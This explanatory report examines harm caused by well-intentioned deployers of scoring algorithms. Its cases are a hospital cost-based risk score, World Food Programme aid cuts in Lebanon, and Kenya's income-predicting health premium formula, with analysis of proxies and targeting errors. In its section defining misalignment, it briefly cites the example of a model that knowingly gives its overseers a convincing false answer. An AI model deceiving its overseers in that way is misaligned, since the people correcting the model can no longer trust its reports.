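# AI harm caused by well-intentioned deployers, and whether safety work neglects it

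## What a well-intentioned deployer is, and the claim that safety work overlooks it

An AI system can work as designed, be used by people who mean well, and still do serious harm. Aid agencies, health ministries, schools, charities and welfare offices use AI and simpler algorithms to stretch scarce money and staff, often by selecting who gets help. A *well-intentioned deployer* is an organisation that uses such a system on or for other people and whose actual and stated aim is to benefit them. Some writers on AI governance argue that AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from AI systems, overlooks these organisations because it has focused on models that pursue the wrong goals and on users who intend harm.

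A hospital triage tool shows how a deployer can harm patients without wishing them ill. American health systems buy software that scores patients by expected need, and they give the highest-scoring patients a place in a programme of extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used product of this type and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The algorithm predicted how much a patient would cost, without using race. Less money is spent on Black patients because they have unequal access to care, so the algorithm underestimated their need.

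### Developer, deployer, user, affected person

In the hospital example, the developer is the company that built the score, and the deployer is the hospital that runs it. The user is the doctor who reads the score. The affected person is the patient, who may never learn that the score exists.

European law draws similar lines. Under the EU's AI Act, whose definitions appear in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a "provider" is roughly the developer, and a "deployer" is any person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except for private use. *Recital 13*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that a system may affect people other than the deployer. Yesiltuna (2026) compares versions of the definition and quotes an earlier one that says "user" instead of "deployer". The distinction between deployer and user matters because the hospital and the doctor make different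 decisions. The hospital decides whether to buy the tool, where to set the cutoff score, and how many minutes a doctor has for checking, while the doctor decides whether to trust the score for a given patient.

One party can also hold two roles. A ministry that commissions a formula and runs it under its own name is both developer and deployer, and someone who types a question to a charity's chatbot is both user and affected person.

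Whether a deployer is well-intentioned is often open to dispute. The hospital's programme exists to help patients with complex needs but also, at least in part, to cut costs, which is why Obermeyer and colleagues call the developer's choice to predict cost reasonable. Most of the organisations at issue have similarly mixed aims. They share a shortage of money, staff or time that pushes them to adopt a system or to run it with little checking. In an invented example from *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025), written by Government Communications, the UK government's communications service, a manager under orders to save money cuts his team on the assumption that AI assistants will take up the work, and the remaining staff burn out while the service gets worse. According to Government Communications, none of the current, mostly technical approaches to AI safety can deal with risks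 like this one, which is a strong form of the claim of neglect. The toolkit supports it with thought experiments, mostly about office staff, so it doesn't establish how often such harm occurs or how bad it gets.

### Misuse and misalignment

*Misuse* is harm that a user deliberately causes with an AI system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of a hacker who uses an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure. The remedy is for the developer to stop the user by training the model to refuse to help, limiting risky capabilities to vetted customers, monitoring requests and guarding the model against theft.

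*Misalignment* is when an AI system acts against its developer's intentions. Shah and colleagues require that the system does so knowingly, in a very broad sense of the word, as when a model gives its overseers a convincing answer that it knows to be false. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) does not require this, and its glossary counts any propensity to act against human intentions, values or norms. The remedy for misalignment is to fix the model through better oversight in training, and to contain it with access controls and monitoring in case the training fails.

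Much of the literature treats these as the two dangers to weigh. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, for instance, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) ask whether techniques that make a future general AI more obedient also make it more useful to people planning a catastrophe. Guarding against either danger would do little in the hospital case. The hospital had no malicious users to screen out, and a model trained to follow its developer's instructions more faithfully would predict cost even better, leaving the same patients below the line. Shah and colleagues also list mistakes and structural risks but leave both outside the scope of their paper.

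Safety researchers have a concept that describes what went wrong with the hospital score fairly well. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines "goal misspecification" as a failure in which the specified objective is an imperfect proxy for the developer's intended goal. But this definition refers to the developer's goal, and in the hospital the deployer turned a cost forecast into a decision about whom to help. The glossary has entries for "AI developer", "deployment" and "deployment environment" but none for the deployer. This omission supports the critics' claim of neglect, but only slightly.

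In this report, "misuse" always involves intent to harm. The AI Act's term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" instead covers any use outside the provider's stated purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour, so a hospital with good intentions could still misuse a tool in the Act's sense.

### Scores, cut-offs and two kinds of error

In its simplest form a predictive score is a weighted sum. The developer takes past records, works out how strongly each trait went along with the outcome of interest, and gives the trait a weight to match:

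score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a trait of the person and each w is that trait's weight. Suppose a tool gives two points for every emergency visit in the past year, one for every long-term medicine and three for heart failure. A patient with two visits, four medicines and heart failure scores 4 + 4 + 3 = 11. More complex methods let the traits interact but still produce one number per person.

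Someone has to set a cut-off before the number can be used to make decisions. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions* (Autor, 2025), a set of MIT lecture slides that reproduces pages of the hospital study, gives the hospital's cut-offs. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctor, who looked at further information and considered whether they would benefit. A percentile cut-off fixes how many people get in, regardless of how sick the next person in the queue is, and an organisation with a fixed budget has little choice but to do something like this.

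Two errors can follow. An *exclusion error* is a person who qualifies for help and whom the system judges not to. An *inclusion error* is a person who does not qualify and whom the system judges to. Take an invented hospital with 1,000 patients, of whom 200 need extra care, and money for 150 places:

| | Needs extra care | Does not need it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets a place | 90 | 60 (inclusion errors) | 150 |
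| Gets no place | 110 (exclusion errors) | 740 | 850 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Even a perfect score would leave out 50 of the 200 people in need, because there are only 150 places. The other 60 exclusion errors occur because 60 places go to people without the need, who are the inclusion errors. In general, exclusion errors equal the number in need, minus the number of places, plus the inclusion errors. The World Bank's 2022 book *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* makes the same argument about poverty programmes: some exclusion is inevitable when the budget is too small for all the poor, and reducing inclusion errors also reduces exclusion errors. A count of wrongly excluded people therefore includes people left out because of the small budget as well as those left out because of the algorithm's scoring errors.

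Published figures use different denominators, so the same 60 inclusion errors can be reported as 40 percent of the places or as 7.5 percent of the people who do not need care. An inclusion error wastes the deployer's money, while an exclusion error leaves a sick patient without the extra care.

### Proxies and the proxy means test

A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for what the deployer cares about. The hospital cared about need, which nobody records directly. Cost looks like a sensible substitute because insurance claims record it and sicker people cost more on average.

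The score predicted cost well. In the top 5 percent of predicted risk, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 a year and White patients $34,059, so the forecasts favoured neither group. But Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so predicted cost understated how ill they were. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. In the simulation, the Black share of automatically enrolled patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

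The 2026 paper *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* says that a conventional validity test would have cleared the model, because cost is a reliable and well-measured quantity. Other organisations relied on cost too. The Society of Actuaries graded the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind on how well they predicted it, and non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies developed and used similar algorithms. Obermeyer and colleagues showed that there were alternatives by training new models on the same data to predict avoidable costs or flare-ups of chronic conditions. These models performed reasonably well on every outcome, including the ones they had not been trained to predict. The study covers only one algorithm at one academic medical centre, a limitation it acknowledges and the 2026 paper *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible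 AI in healthcare* repeats.

The standard proxy in anti-poverty programmes is the *proxy means test*, a formula that estimates a household's income or spending from visible traits. Many governments use it where most people farm or work informally, because they have no tax records to show who is poor. *Reaching Poor People* (Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle, 2017) describes how it works. Statisticians use a national survey of household consumption to calculate how consumption varies with things an official can see, such as family size, the material of the dwelling, or whether there is a radio. Those relationships become the weights in the formula. An official then records each applicant's traits, and the formula returns an estimate.

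The estimates are least accurate for the poorest households, where accuracy matters most. Visible traits explain only part of what a household spends, so the formula pulls its predictions towards the average. A family that has just lost its only wage, for example, still has the same walls and radio, so its estimate stays the same. In the African countries that Brown and colleagues studied, the test overestimated the consumption of the poorest fifth of households by 50 to 100 percent. With a fixed poverty line, it therefore classed many of them as not poor, missing 95 percent of the poor in Ethiopia and 55 percent in Nigeria. An agency that instead takes the lowest-scoring fifth avoids some of this error, because only the ranking counts. The test did keep out many households that were not poor, at least halving the inclusion error rate in most countries. But for a fixed budget, a common form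 of the test reduced poverty only slightly more than giving everyone the same payment.

The method is nevertheless widespread. *Beyond the World Bank* (2024), published by the Bretton Woods Project, an advocacy group critical of the Bank, reports that more than 50 countries have social registries, the databases that governments use to select households. Most of them rely on proxy means tests. The Bank's 2022 book acknowledges that the method has "inbuilt statistical error" and is hard for people to understand, but argues that governments should consider every option because countries differ.

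### Why simple formulas count as evidence

Many of the cases involve statistics of this sort rather than modern AI. The systems behind the World Food Programme's work in Lebanon, Kenya's health insurance, England's 2020 exam grades, Wisconsin's dropout warnings and the welfare checks in Australia and Amsterdam all use formulas or fairly small predictive models. Some might not meet the AI Act's definition, which requires a system that "infers" from its input how to produce an output. Two cases involve language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Penda Health, a chain of Kenyan clinics, uses one during consultations, and the eating-disorder chatbot Tessa began with scripted replies before its vendor added generative ones.

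The older cases are still evidence because the deployer is in the same position. It has too little money or staff, relies on a system few of its employees could explain, and applies the results to people who mostly cannot go elsewhere. These conditions don't depend on how the software works. However, anyone who has the weights of a formula can recalculate a decision by hand, which nobody can do with a language model, so errors are probably harder for a deployer to find than the older cases suggest. The older cases are also of little use for understanding failures specific to language models, such as fabricating information in fluent prose.

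Cases this different can be compared by asking what the deployer wanted, what was scarce, what the system actually computed, who bore the errors, and what stopped or corrected them. The hospital wanted to help patients with complex needs and to save money, and places in the programme were scarce. The software computed next year's cost, and the errors fell on Black patients who were sicker than their scores implied. The correction came from outside. Researchers usually have to guess how such algorithms work because most are proprietary, but Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs, the outputs and the objective, along with health records to compare them against.

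## An aid agency cuts its food programme: the World Food Programme in Lebanon

The World Food Programme (WFP), the United Nations' food aid agency, started giving food parcels to Lebanese families in 2020, during a financial crisis that the pandemic and the explosion in Beirut's port made worse. Each parcel held about 20 kilograms of rice, pasta, lentils, oil and other basics, worth about $32. A household received one parcel a month for every two members, up to three parcels. By 2023 the programme reached 73,520 households, more than 5 percent of the population. Funding fell and WFP's priorities shifted. In January 2024 the agency reviewed 58,501 of these households and kept only 25,160, leaving the rest of the caseload for a second review in July.

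The effects of this cut are unusually well documented because WFP chose at random which selection method each household faced. *Targeting Humanitarian Aid in Crisis* (Baliki, Cruz and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The study is not fully independent, because WFP's own evaluation office ran it with an outside research organisation, the International Security and Development Center. However, the researchers publicly registered in advance the outcomes they would measure, in *Re-targeting Humanitarian Assistance* (Baliki, Dunsch and Guariso, 2025).

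### How WFP chose

WFP first decided how many households to keep in the programme. It estimated that 43 percent of households consumed less than a basic basket of goods costing $71 per person a month, and set the number of places to match that share.

Identifying those households was harder. A proper interview about spending takes one and a half to three hours, so interviewing the whole list would have taken roughly 90,000 to 175,000 hours. Families may also misremember what they spent, or misreport it if they know aid depends on the answer. WFP therefore advises its offices against selecting people on self-reported spending or food consumption. Instead, its staff held shorter interviews with all 58,501 households about things that are easier to check, such as family size, schooling, disability and appliances.

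Three of the four methods were proxy means tests based on these traits. The analysts built them from a national survey of about 3,600 households in early 2023, after removing the richest quarter so that the sample looked more like WFP's recipients. They used lasso, a form of regression that gives a weight of zero to traits that add little to the prediction. They then ranked the households by predicted score, and WFP kept the 43 percent who came out as most vulnerable. The tests differed in what they predicted:

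- **Spending per person.** This was the Lebanon office's usual approach.
- **Food consumption.** The outcome was a score from 0 to 112 based on how often a household ate each of several food groups in the past week.
- **A combined food-security index.** It brings together spending, food consumption and the household's capacity to cope with shocks, for instance whether it has had to borrow money or take children out of school.

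The spending formula explained about 56 percent of the variation in spending among households the analysts had held back for testing. The models the team tried explained only 13 to 27 percent of the variation in food consumption.

The fourth method was a weighted checklist. WFP and its partners asked 28 aid practitioners and researchers to rank the traits that should count for or against a family, and turned the rankings into points. Having no income added 27 points, a widowed, divorced or single head of household added 23.4, and a female head added 15. Owning a car subtracted 27 points and owning a washing machine subtracted 14. A widow with no income would score 65.4 on these items, or 38.4 if she owned a car. The checklist can be built without survey data to train on, and a field worker can explain it.

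The methods selected noticeably different households. Women headed 53 percent of the households that WFP kept under the checklist, against 25 to 32 percent under the three formulas. The formulas also often selected different households from one another, and the average correlation between their selections was 0.55.

### Four equal groups

WFP divided the 58,501 households at random into four groups of about 14,600, applied a different method to each, and kept 43 percent of each group in the programme. The researchers also worked out whether each household would have qualified under the other three methods. About 13 percent of households qualified under all four methods and 26 percent under none. For the remaining 61 percent, the outcome depended on which group they were assigned to.

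This made it possible to measure the effect of losing aid. For example, of the households that qualified under the spending and food-consumption formulas but not under the other two methods, half were randomly placed in groups where they kept their parcels and half in groups where they lost them. Later differences between the halves therefore come from the loss of aid. Interviewers, who did not know which households had lost aid, surveyed a sample of about 6,400 in May and June 2024 and again in early 2025.

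The choice of method made little difference to each group's average results, counting both those kept on the programme and those dropped. Food consumption, food spending and mental well-being were about the same in all four groups. The clearest difference was in a 0-to-56 index of how often families skip meals, borrow food or cut portions. After a year it averaged 16.03 in the checklist group and 14.90 in the spending group, but the statistical evidence is weak even for this gap. The trial was large enough to detect differences of about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is small by the usual conventions.

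This result is easy to misread because an average over everyone doesn't show who was helped, and it can stay flat while thousands of families lose their places to others. Every group also had the same number of places, but probably not the same amount of food. Parcels depended on family size, and the households kept under the checklist had about 1.5 fewer members on average than those kept under the spending formula.

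The methods did differ in which households lost aid. Of the households dropped under the checklist, 38 percent had below-median assets, against 30 percent under the formulas. Under the spending formula, the families that WFP kept were skipping and shrinking meals more than the families it dropped, even though they still received parcels. Under the checklist, the two groups did so about equally. Baliki and colleagues conclude that the checklist was less precise, which seems likely, but they also mention that the food may have made more difference to the families kept under the checklist. An asset index also leaves out disability and old age, which the experts weighted heavily, so it may understate what the checklist got right.

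About 52 percent of dropped households appealed. The rate was 50 percent under the spending formula and 56 percent under the checklist. It was also 50 percent among households that qualified under none of the methods, compared with 62 percent among those that qualified under three. Need therefore had some influence on who appealed, but the rate was high even among families that every method ranked as better off, so most appeals were probably a response to losing aid more than to a mistake in the ranking.

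By June 2024 WFP had reversed its decision in fewer than 1 percent of appeals, and it later accepted about another 2 percent. The agency had told these families by text message that "your family did not qualify for assistance in 2024" and invited them to appeal, but did not mention the shortage of money.

### What losing the parcels did

The table shows how losing aid affected the 61 percent of households whose outcome depended on the method. A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely households differ from one another.

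| Outcome | After about 6 months | After about 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Food consumption score (0–112) | 1.5 points lower | no clear difference |
| Days a week eating beans, lentils or chickpeas | 0.33 fewer | 0.20 fewer |
| Monthly spending on food | $13.42 higher | $11.00 higher |
| Index of skipped meals, borrowed food and similar (0–56) | 0.70 higher | 1.26 higher |
| Life satisfaction | 0.11 SD lower | 0.18 SD lower |
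| Trust in UN agencies and charities | 0.25 SD lower | 0.13 SD lower |

Families bought some of the missing food themselves, largely on credit. But the extra $13 was worth only about 40 percent of one parcel, and a family of four had been getting two. After six months the dropped households were 4 percentage points more likely to have sold household belongings. After a year they were 3 points more likely to have cut back on utility payments and 2 points more likely to have sold things they needed to earn a living, such as tools. The researchers found no effect on school enrolment and no increase in desperate measures such as begging.

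These harms are moderate, and the average food score stayed well within the range WFP considers acceptable. However, the 12-month estimates of harm are probably too low, because 74 percent of the dropped households had received emergency cash by the second survey. WFP began paying this cash to households outside the food programme in the affected areas after war with Israel escalated in September 2024. For a family of six, it could be worth more than the parcels had been.

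WFP also tested whether a warning would help. It gave 960 of the dropped households six more months of parcels, until June 2024. By early 2025 they were in much the same position as families who had lost aid in January 2024, and Baliki and colleagues suggest that they had been too poor to save or store anything. The test was weak, though. The first text message told these families only that they would receive food from January to June, and WFP did not state clearly until April that aid would then stop. Because of a mistake in the survey firm's list, interviewers also reached only 31 percent of the group in the first round, when any preparation would have been visible.

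### Harm from the cut and harm from the rule

These results combine two kinds of harm. *Harm from scarcity* is what families would have suffered even if WFP had used the best possible rule on the same budget. *Harm from the selection rule* is the additional harm the actual rule caused by dropping families who needed the food more than some families it kept.

With 25,160 places, any rule leaves out 33,341 households, or 57 percent, and a better one could only have changed which families they were.

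The evaluation's counts give a rough idea of how much room there was for improvement. Of the households that lost aid, 15,295, or nearly half, qualified under none of the four methods, so switching methods would not have helped them. Another 3,087 qualified under three methods but lost their parcels because WFP had assigned them to the fourth. Meanwhile, 3,398 households kept their parcels although they qualified only under the method assigned to them. WFP could have given places from this last group to the 3,087 without helping fewer households overall, though it would have needed more parcels if the families it added were larger than those they replaced.

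Such a swap would have been worth making. In the first six months, families that qualified under three methods did not manage to raise their food spending after losing aid, while families that qualified under only one did. Baliki and colleagues therefore recommend combining methods, and WFP has begun piloting the idea in Lebanon. In *Targeting Humanitarian Aid in Crisis*, WFP's short summary of the evaluation, Dunsch goes further and reports as a finding that combined methods select more vulnerable households. None of the four groups used a combined method, so this claim is an inference, though a reasonable one, from the appeals and the larger losses of the families concerned.

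All four methods could misjudge the same family, so disagreement between them is not the same as error. A second approach starts from WFP's own definition of need. The agency had set the number of places to match its estimate of how many households were below the basic basket. A perfect ranking would then have given food to every household below that line, so any that missed out would be a failure of the rule. The number of such households is unknown because nobody measured what all 58,501 consumed. *Targeting humanitarian aid using administrative data* (Altındağ, O'Connell and colleagues, 2020) describes a related formula for Syrian refugees in Lebanon that missed about 27 percent of the households it should have identified. The same error rate here would mean about 6,800 families wrongly left out.

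Very roughly, between a tenth and a fifth of the dropped households lost their food because of the rule. They probably bore a larger share of the suffering, because they were poorer than the rest. The remaining households lost their food because there was not enough money, and no improvement to the formula would have helped them without taking a parcel from someone else. This division depends on where WFP set the cutoff. The 43 percent came from a survey after analysts had removed the richest quarter, and removing a different share would have changed the figure. A check among recipients found a similar share, 44 percent, but those families were still getting parcels when they answered.

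Counting all 33,341 households as hurt by the algorithm would therefore overstate its effect several times over. But the formula may also make a cut easier to carry out and easier to present as a finding about the families themselves, as the text message did when it told people they had not qualified. The trial cannot show whether WFP would have fought harder for funds, or spread the food more thinly, without a way to rank people.

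### Cash for Syrian refugees

WFP and UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, run a separate cash programme for Syrian refugees in Lebanon, and since 2016 they have used a formula to help choose who receives the money. According to a paper by Altındağ and colleagues, three of whom worked for UNHCR, the agencies did this because they had no spending data for most refugees. Visiting every household would have required a large trained workforce, which chronically underfunded programmes struggle to pay for, and people sometimes misreport what they own. UNHCR had already recorded each registered family's size, ages, education, former occupations and disabilities. The team used a survey of 4,364 households to calculate how these details related to spending, and could then score the other families without visiting them.

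Altındağ and colleagues found this almost as accurate as a formula based on a new survey of the whole population. About 31 percent of the households it selected did not count as severely vulnerable, and it missed 27 percent of those that did. But in a programme with places for half of all refugees, it would have given aid to about three-quarters of the poorest tenth, compared with half under a lottery.

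Those figures date from 2018, when the cut-off was $87 per person a month. The median household spent almost exactly that, so the category split the refugee population roughly in half. Lebanon's economy then collapsed. *The hidden costs of opaque targeting* (De Soye and Saghir, 2026) cites a 2022 evaluation of the joint cash programme in which about 90 percent of refugee households counted as severely vulnerable. At that rate, random selection would pick a severely vulnerable household about nine times in ten. The agencies could still try to find the very poorest, but people who have fled a war and lost most of what they owned look much alike in a registration database. Many families on either side of the cut-off probably differed by less than the formula's margin of error.

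A later experiment also suggests that fine-tuning the rules had limited value. *Geographic poverty targeting in social protection programs* (Altındağ, O'Connell and Achour, 2024) compared four ways of dividing the refugee cash between districts in 2021–22. The choice of method changed how much aid about 35 percent of households received, but the programme's benefits were broadly similar under all four. The exception was school enrolment, which rose by 7 to 9 percentage points only under the two rules based on consumption.

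Refugees could not see how the formula worked. According to the 2024 paper, only a small number of UN staff had access to the scores, and neither refugees nor field workers could manipulate them. This is a good reason for secrecy, since a family that knew the weights could adjust its answers. But in a study led by de Soye, 150 Syrians and Lebanese in 12 focus groups described the selection as inconsistent and seemingly a matter of luck. According to de Soye and Saghir, the formula's opacity contributed most to the spread of misinformation about aid, including the belief among Lebanese people that it favoured Syrians. Both writers argue for universal benefits instead of targeting, and the 150 participants are not a representative sample. The trial among Lebanese households offers partial support. Six months after losing their parcels, families trusted migrants slightly less, by 0.08 standard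 deviations, possibly because aid to Syrians had continued. However, all the dropped families received the same unexplained message, so the trial cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of losing food.

Outside scrutiny was limited too. CAMEALEON, a consortium that monitors WFP's cash aid in Lebanon, had trouble getting data from the agency, according to the *Independent Evaluation of CAMEALEON*. The consortium could make few formal recommendations about the targeting system, because WFP shared it with UNHCR, which was not part of the monitoring arrangement.

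The agencies still use a formula, now alongside other criteria. According to WFP's information for refugees, *2026 Targeting Cycle* (2026), for the three months from June 2026 they gave priority to poor families, families in areas hit by the recent fighting and families at high risk of violence or abuse. There was no appeals process this time. WFP said this was because the cycle was short, vulnerable families far outnumbered the places, and it had already committed all the money to reach as many people as possible. Appeals cannot create places, and in the Lebanese programme they had changed very little. But they are one of the few ways a family can report an error in its record, and during those months a family left out because of such an error had no separate procedure for contesting it.

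## A health ministry predicts incomes: Kenya's insurance premiums

WFP used its formulas in Lebanon to rank households, so the predicted amounts could be wrong as long as poorer families still ranked below richer ones. Kenya's health ministry uses the same kind of formula to set health insurance premiums, so a household owes more if the formula overestimates its income.

In 2023 only about a quarter of Kenyans had health cover, and most of those had formal jobs. The rest paid for hospital care themselves, often with money from friends and relatives, according to *Kenya's President Rushed Through Universal Health Reforms* (allAfrica, 2026) by Zil Audi-Poquillon, who studied the reform for a doctorate. President William Ruto's government promised cover for everyone, and in October 2024 it replaced the state insurer, the National Hospital Insurance Fund (NHIF), with the Social Health Authority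 (SHA). Every Kenyan must register, and each household owes 2.75 percent of its income, with a minimum of 300 shillings (about $2.30) a month.

Employers deduct the premiums of salaried workers. But 83 percent of the workforce is informal, according to The Elephant, a Kenyan magazine, and has no reliable income records. Under the old fund, these workers could join voluntarily for a flat 500 shillings a month. To charge them by ability to pay, the ministry needed income figures for millions of households and chose to predict them.

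### How the formula sets a premium

Applicants answer questions about their home, belongings and family, such as whether their toilet flushes and whether they own a bicycle. The formula uses 43 such traits, according to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that helped reconstruct it. Its developers estimated the weights from a 2021 government survey of about 17,000 households. They used ordinary least squares regression, which minimizes the sum of the squared prediction errors. The formula predicts the logarithm of consumption per person, a scale on which equal steps represent equal percentage changes. Urban and rural households have separate weights. SHA treats the prediction as income and charges 2.75 percent of it.

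Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026) illustrates this with a farming family of four whose income is 11,000 shillings a month. Owning their home adds 3,287 shillings to the estimate and a phone adds 2,970, while an iron roof subtracts 1,710. The final estimate is 18,500 shillings, so the family owes about 509 a month instead of 303. They have just had a poor harvest, which the questions do not cover.

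### Why it overcharges the poorest

This error follows mathematically from least-squares regression. Let y be the logarithm of a household's true consumption, with mean μ and standard deviation σ across all households, and let ŷ be the prediction. Least squares leaves errors that are uncorrelated with the predictions, because otherwise changing the weights could reduce the sum of squared errors. The covariance of ŷ and y therefore equals the variance of ŷ. R² is the share of the variance in y that the predictions account for, so both quantities equal R²σ².

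The slope of the line that relates predictions to true values is their covariance divided by the variance of y, or R²σ²/σ² = R². Hence, for households whose true value is y:

average ŷ = μ + R²(y − μ)

A household z standard deviations below the mean has a true value of μ − zσ, but its average prediction is only R²z standard deviations below the mean. The prediction is too high by (1 − R²)zσ. Differences between logarithms correspond to ratios between amounts, so:

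predicted ÷ true = e^((1 − R²)zσ)

The rural formula has an R² of about 0.46. With z = 2 and an illustrative σ of 0.6, the exponent is 0.54 × 2 × 0.6 = 0.648, and predicted income is about 1.9 times true income. The table gives the ratio for other households with the same σ.

| True position of the household | Rural formula (R² = 0.46) | Urban formula (R² = 0.66) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations below the mean | 1.91 | 1.50 |
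| 1 below | 1.38 | 1.23 |
| At the mean | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 above | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 2 above | 0.52 | 0.66 |

The calculation assumes that true and predicted values are both normally distributed on the log scale, which makes the relationship an exact straight line. It also assumes that the formula works as well on new applicants as on the survey. The ratios describe a typical household, and individual households vary around them. If σ were 0.8 instead of 0.6, the ratio for the poorest rural households in the table would be about 2.4.

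The share of poor households whose incomes the formula overestimates does not depend on σ. Under the same assumptions, the formula overestimates incomes for about 86 percent of rural households and 76 percent of urban households among those one standard deviation below the mean.

The ministry could correct the average error by stretching the predictions away from the mean, but that would also magnify the random errors. In the rural formula, the typical random error would grow from a factor of about 1.35 to about 1.9 in either direction. Many poor families would then be billed very little, but many others would still be billed far too much. Reducing both kinds of error requires information that predicts consumption better.

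The minimum premium limits the harm that overestimates do to the poorest households. A household owes more than 300 shillings only if its predicted income exceeds about 10,900 shillings a month. If the prediction is below that level, an overestimate adds nothing to the premium, although 300 shillings is already more than 2.75 percent of the household's income.

### The audit

In May 2026 Lighthouse Reports, the Kenyan newsroom Africa Uncensored and The Guardian published an audit of the formula. SHA had ignored a request for the details in August 2025 and replied in November only after the country's Ombudsman ordered it to. It disclosed the equation and the list of traits but not the weights. The reporters obtained the 2021 survey from the national statistics bureau and used 80 percent of the households to estimate the weights. They then predicted the consumption of the remaining 20 percent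 and compared the predictions with the survey's figures.

The replica had an R² of 0.66 for urban households and 0.46 for rural ones. It overestimated 80 percent of the poorest households and underestimated more than 60 percent of the richest. Of the households in the poorest 40 percent, it placed 39 percent above that group. A random ranking would have misplaced 60 percent, so the formula does contain information about who is poor. It did worse further down, and misplaced more than half of the poorest quarter. (The newspaper People Daily's *SHA responds to Africa Uncensored exposé over varying charges and salary deductions* (2026) attributes to the investigation a claim that 80 to 90 percent of people will be overcharged, but the audit's 80 percent applies only to the poorest households.)

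Poor households were more likely to be misjudged if they had something that usually goes with a higher income, such as electricity or a secondary education. One woman in the survey lived alone in Meru County, worked as a farmhand and ate less than she wanted to. The replica put her income at nearly twice the true figure, partly because she had electricity and had finished high school.

The replica may differ from the formula SHA runs, because SHA could have cleaned the data or adjusted the predictions in ways it did not disclose. SHA has since said that some of the questions are for future modelling and do not affect current premiums, so the live version may use fewer traits, which would probably make it less accurate. But academics at three universities reviewed the replica, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026). Its R² values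 are also close to those in a working paper that uses the same survey and was written by at least one researcher who helped develop SHA's system. The main finding is also what we would expect mathematically from any least-squares formula with an R² in this range.

How much SHA overcharges people in practice is less certain. Real applicants fill in the form themselves, and some may leave out a phone or a radio, which would lower their bills. SHA says it tries to take the answers from government databases instead. Nobody has compared the premiums SHA actually charges with what those households earn, so the number of Kenyans who pay too much is unknown.

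### What officials knew before the launch

The designers knew the formula would make such errors. David Khaoya, a health economist, worked on an early version for Palladium, a consultancy that advised the ministry with American aid money. He told the reporters that the government had to choose between classifying the poor and the rich correctly, and that it gave priority to classifying the rich correctly. He said a rich person who gets a low bill "will never own up", but a poor person who gets a high one has a reason to appeal.

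This reasoning depends on an appeals process that poor people can use and that corrects mistakes. Florence Atieno, who lives in a poor part of Nairobi and struggled to pay while pregnant, tried the automated appeal line, which rejected her request without giving a reason. One case doesn't show how appeals usually go, but even a successful appeal can harm a family that needs treatment now if the correction is slow. The choice also seems to have failed in its purpose, because the replica still underestimated the incomes of most of the richest households.

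IDinsight, an international data consultancy that SHA had hired to evaluate the system, also warned it in writing. In its final report, delivered at the end of September 2024, days before the launch, IDinsight called the model "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". The survey included too many middle-income households and very few from the poorest areas, and it was out of date after several economic shocks. IDinsight thought that without new data, the formula was "highly likely to miscalculate" what people should pay.

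No new national data existed, so IDinsight proposed changing the model and giving people a way to contest their premiums. The revised version would first sort households into low, middle and high incomes, then use a separate model for each group to place them in a narrower band. Fixed rules would override some results. For example, a household whose head was retired or not working would go straight into the band of 5,000 to 10,000 shillings.

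IDinsight estimated that its changes improved predictions for low-income households by 7 percent, but it did not guarantee an overall improvement. The reporters rebuilt the revised model and found that it put 47 percent of households in the correct income band, compared with 54 percent for the original formula, and overcharged a larger share of low-income households.

These results may not contradict each other. IDinsight had run its own survey, while the reporters tested the changes against the 2021 survey. The changes were partly meant to correct that survey's faults, so a model that fits households in 2024 could well score worse on the 2021 data. Neither test shows how the revised model would have performed nationwide, and IDinsight said it could not give accuracy figures without current, representative data.

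It is also unclear whether SHA adopted the changes. In November 2025 it told the reporters that the original formula was in use. In May 2026 it said it had used input from outside experts to improve the tool, but did not specify what had changed.

People inside and outside the government also gave warnings, though these were reported mostly by anonymous sources. One source told the reporters that the World Bank and the International Labour Organization had cautioned that the system would struggle with ordinary Kenyans' irregular earnings. Another described resistance in the health ministry and pressure to go ahead from "a very high place". Audi-Poquillon's account of the law, which draws on 48 interviews, is consistent with this. The president's office ran the reform, and Parliament's scrutiny period shrank from 14 days to three.

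According to one engineer, the government also asked, after seeing revenue projections, whether the model could be made to bring in more money. If that is true, the ministry had mixed aims, as the American hospital did. It wanted to insure the poor, and it needed their contributions to help pay for the insurance. The Australian and Dutch welfare cases raise more sharply the question of whether a deployer that proceeds despite such warnings still acts in good faith.

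### The authority's reply and the old flat rate

SHA answered the audit on 6 May 2026. It argued that NHIF had been unfair to the poor, because a worker earning 10,000 shillings a month paid 500, or 5 percent, while someone earning a million paid 1,700, or 0.17 percent. SHA said a single rate of 2.75 percent would correct this. It also described proxy means testing as a "globally recognised best practice", according to People Daily's *SHA defends AI means testing system after exposé* (2026).

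The case against the old fund is strong, and charging a percentage of income is fairer in principle. But SHA's example depends on knowing the worker's income. With a correct estimate, a household on 10,000 shillings would owe the minimum of 300 a month, 200 less than under the flat rate. If the formula overestimated its income by a factor of 1.9, the household would owe about 525, slightly more than the flat rate.

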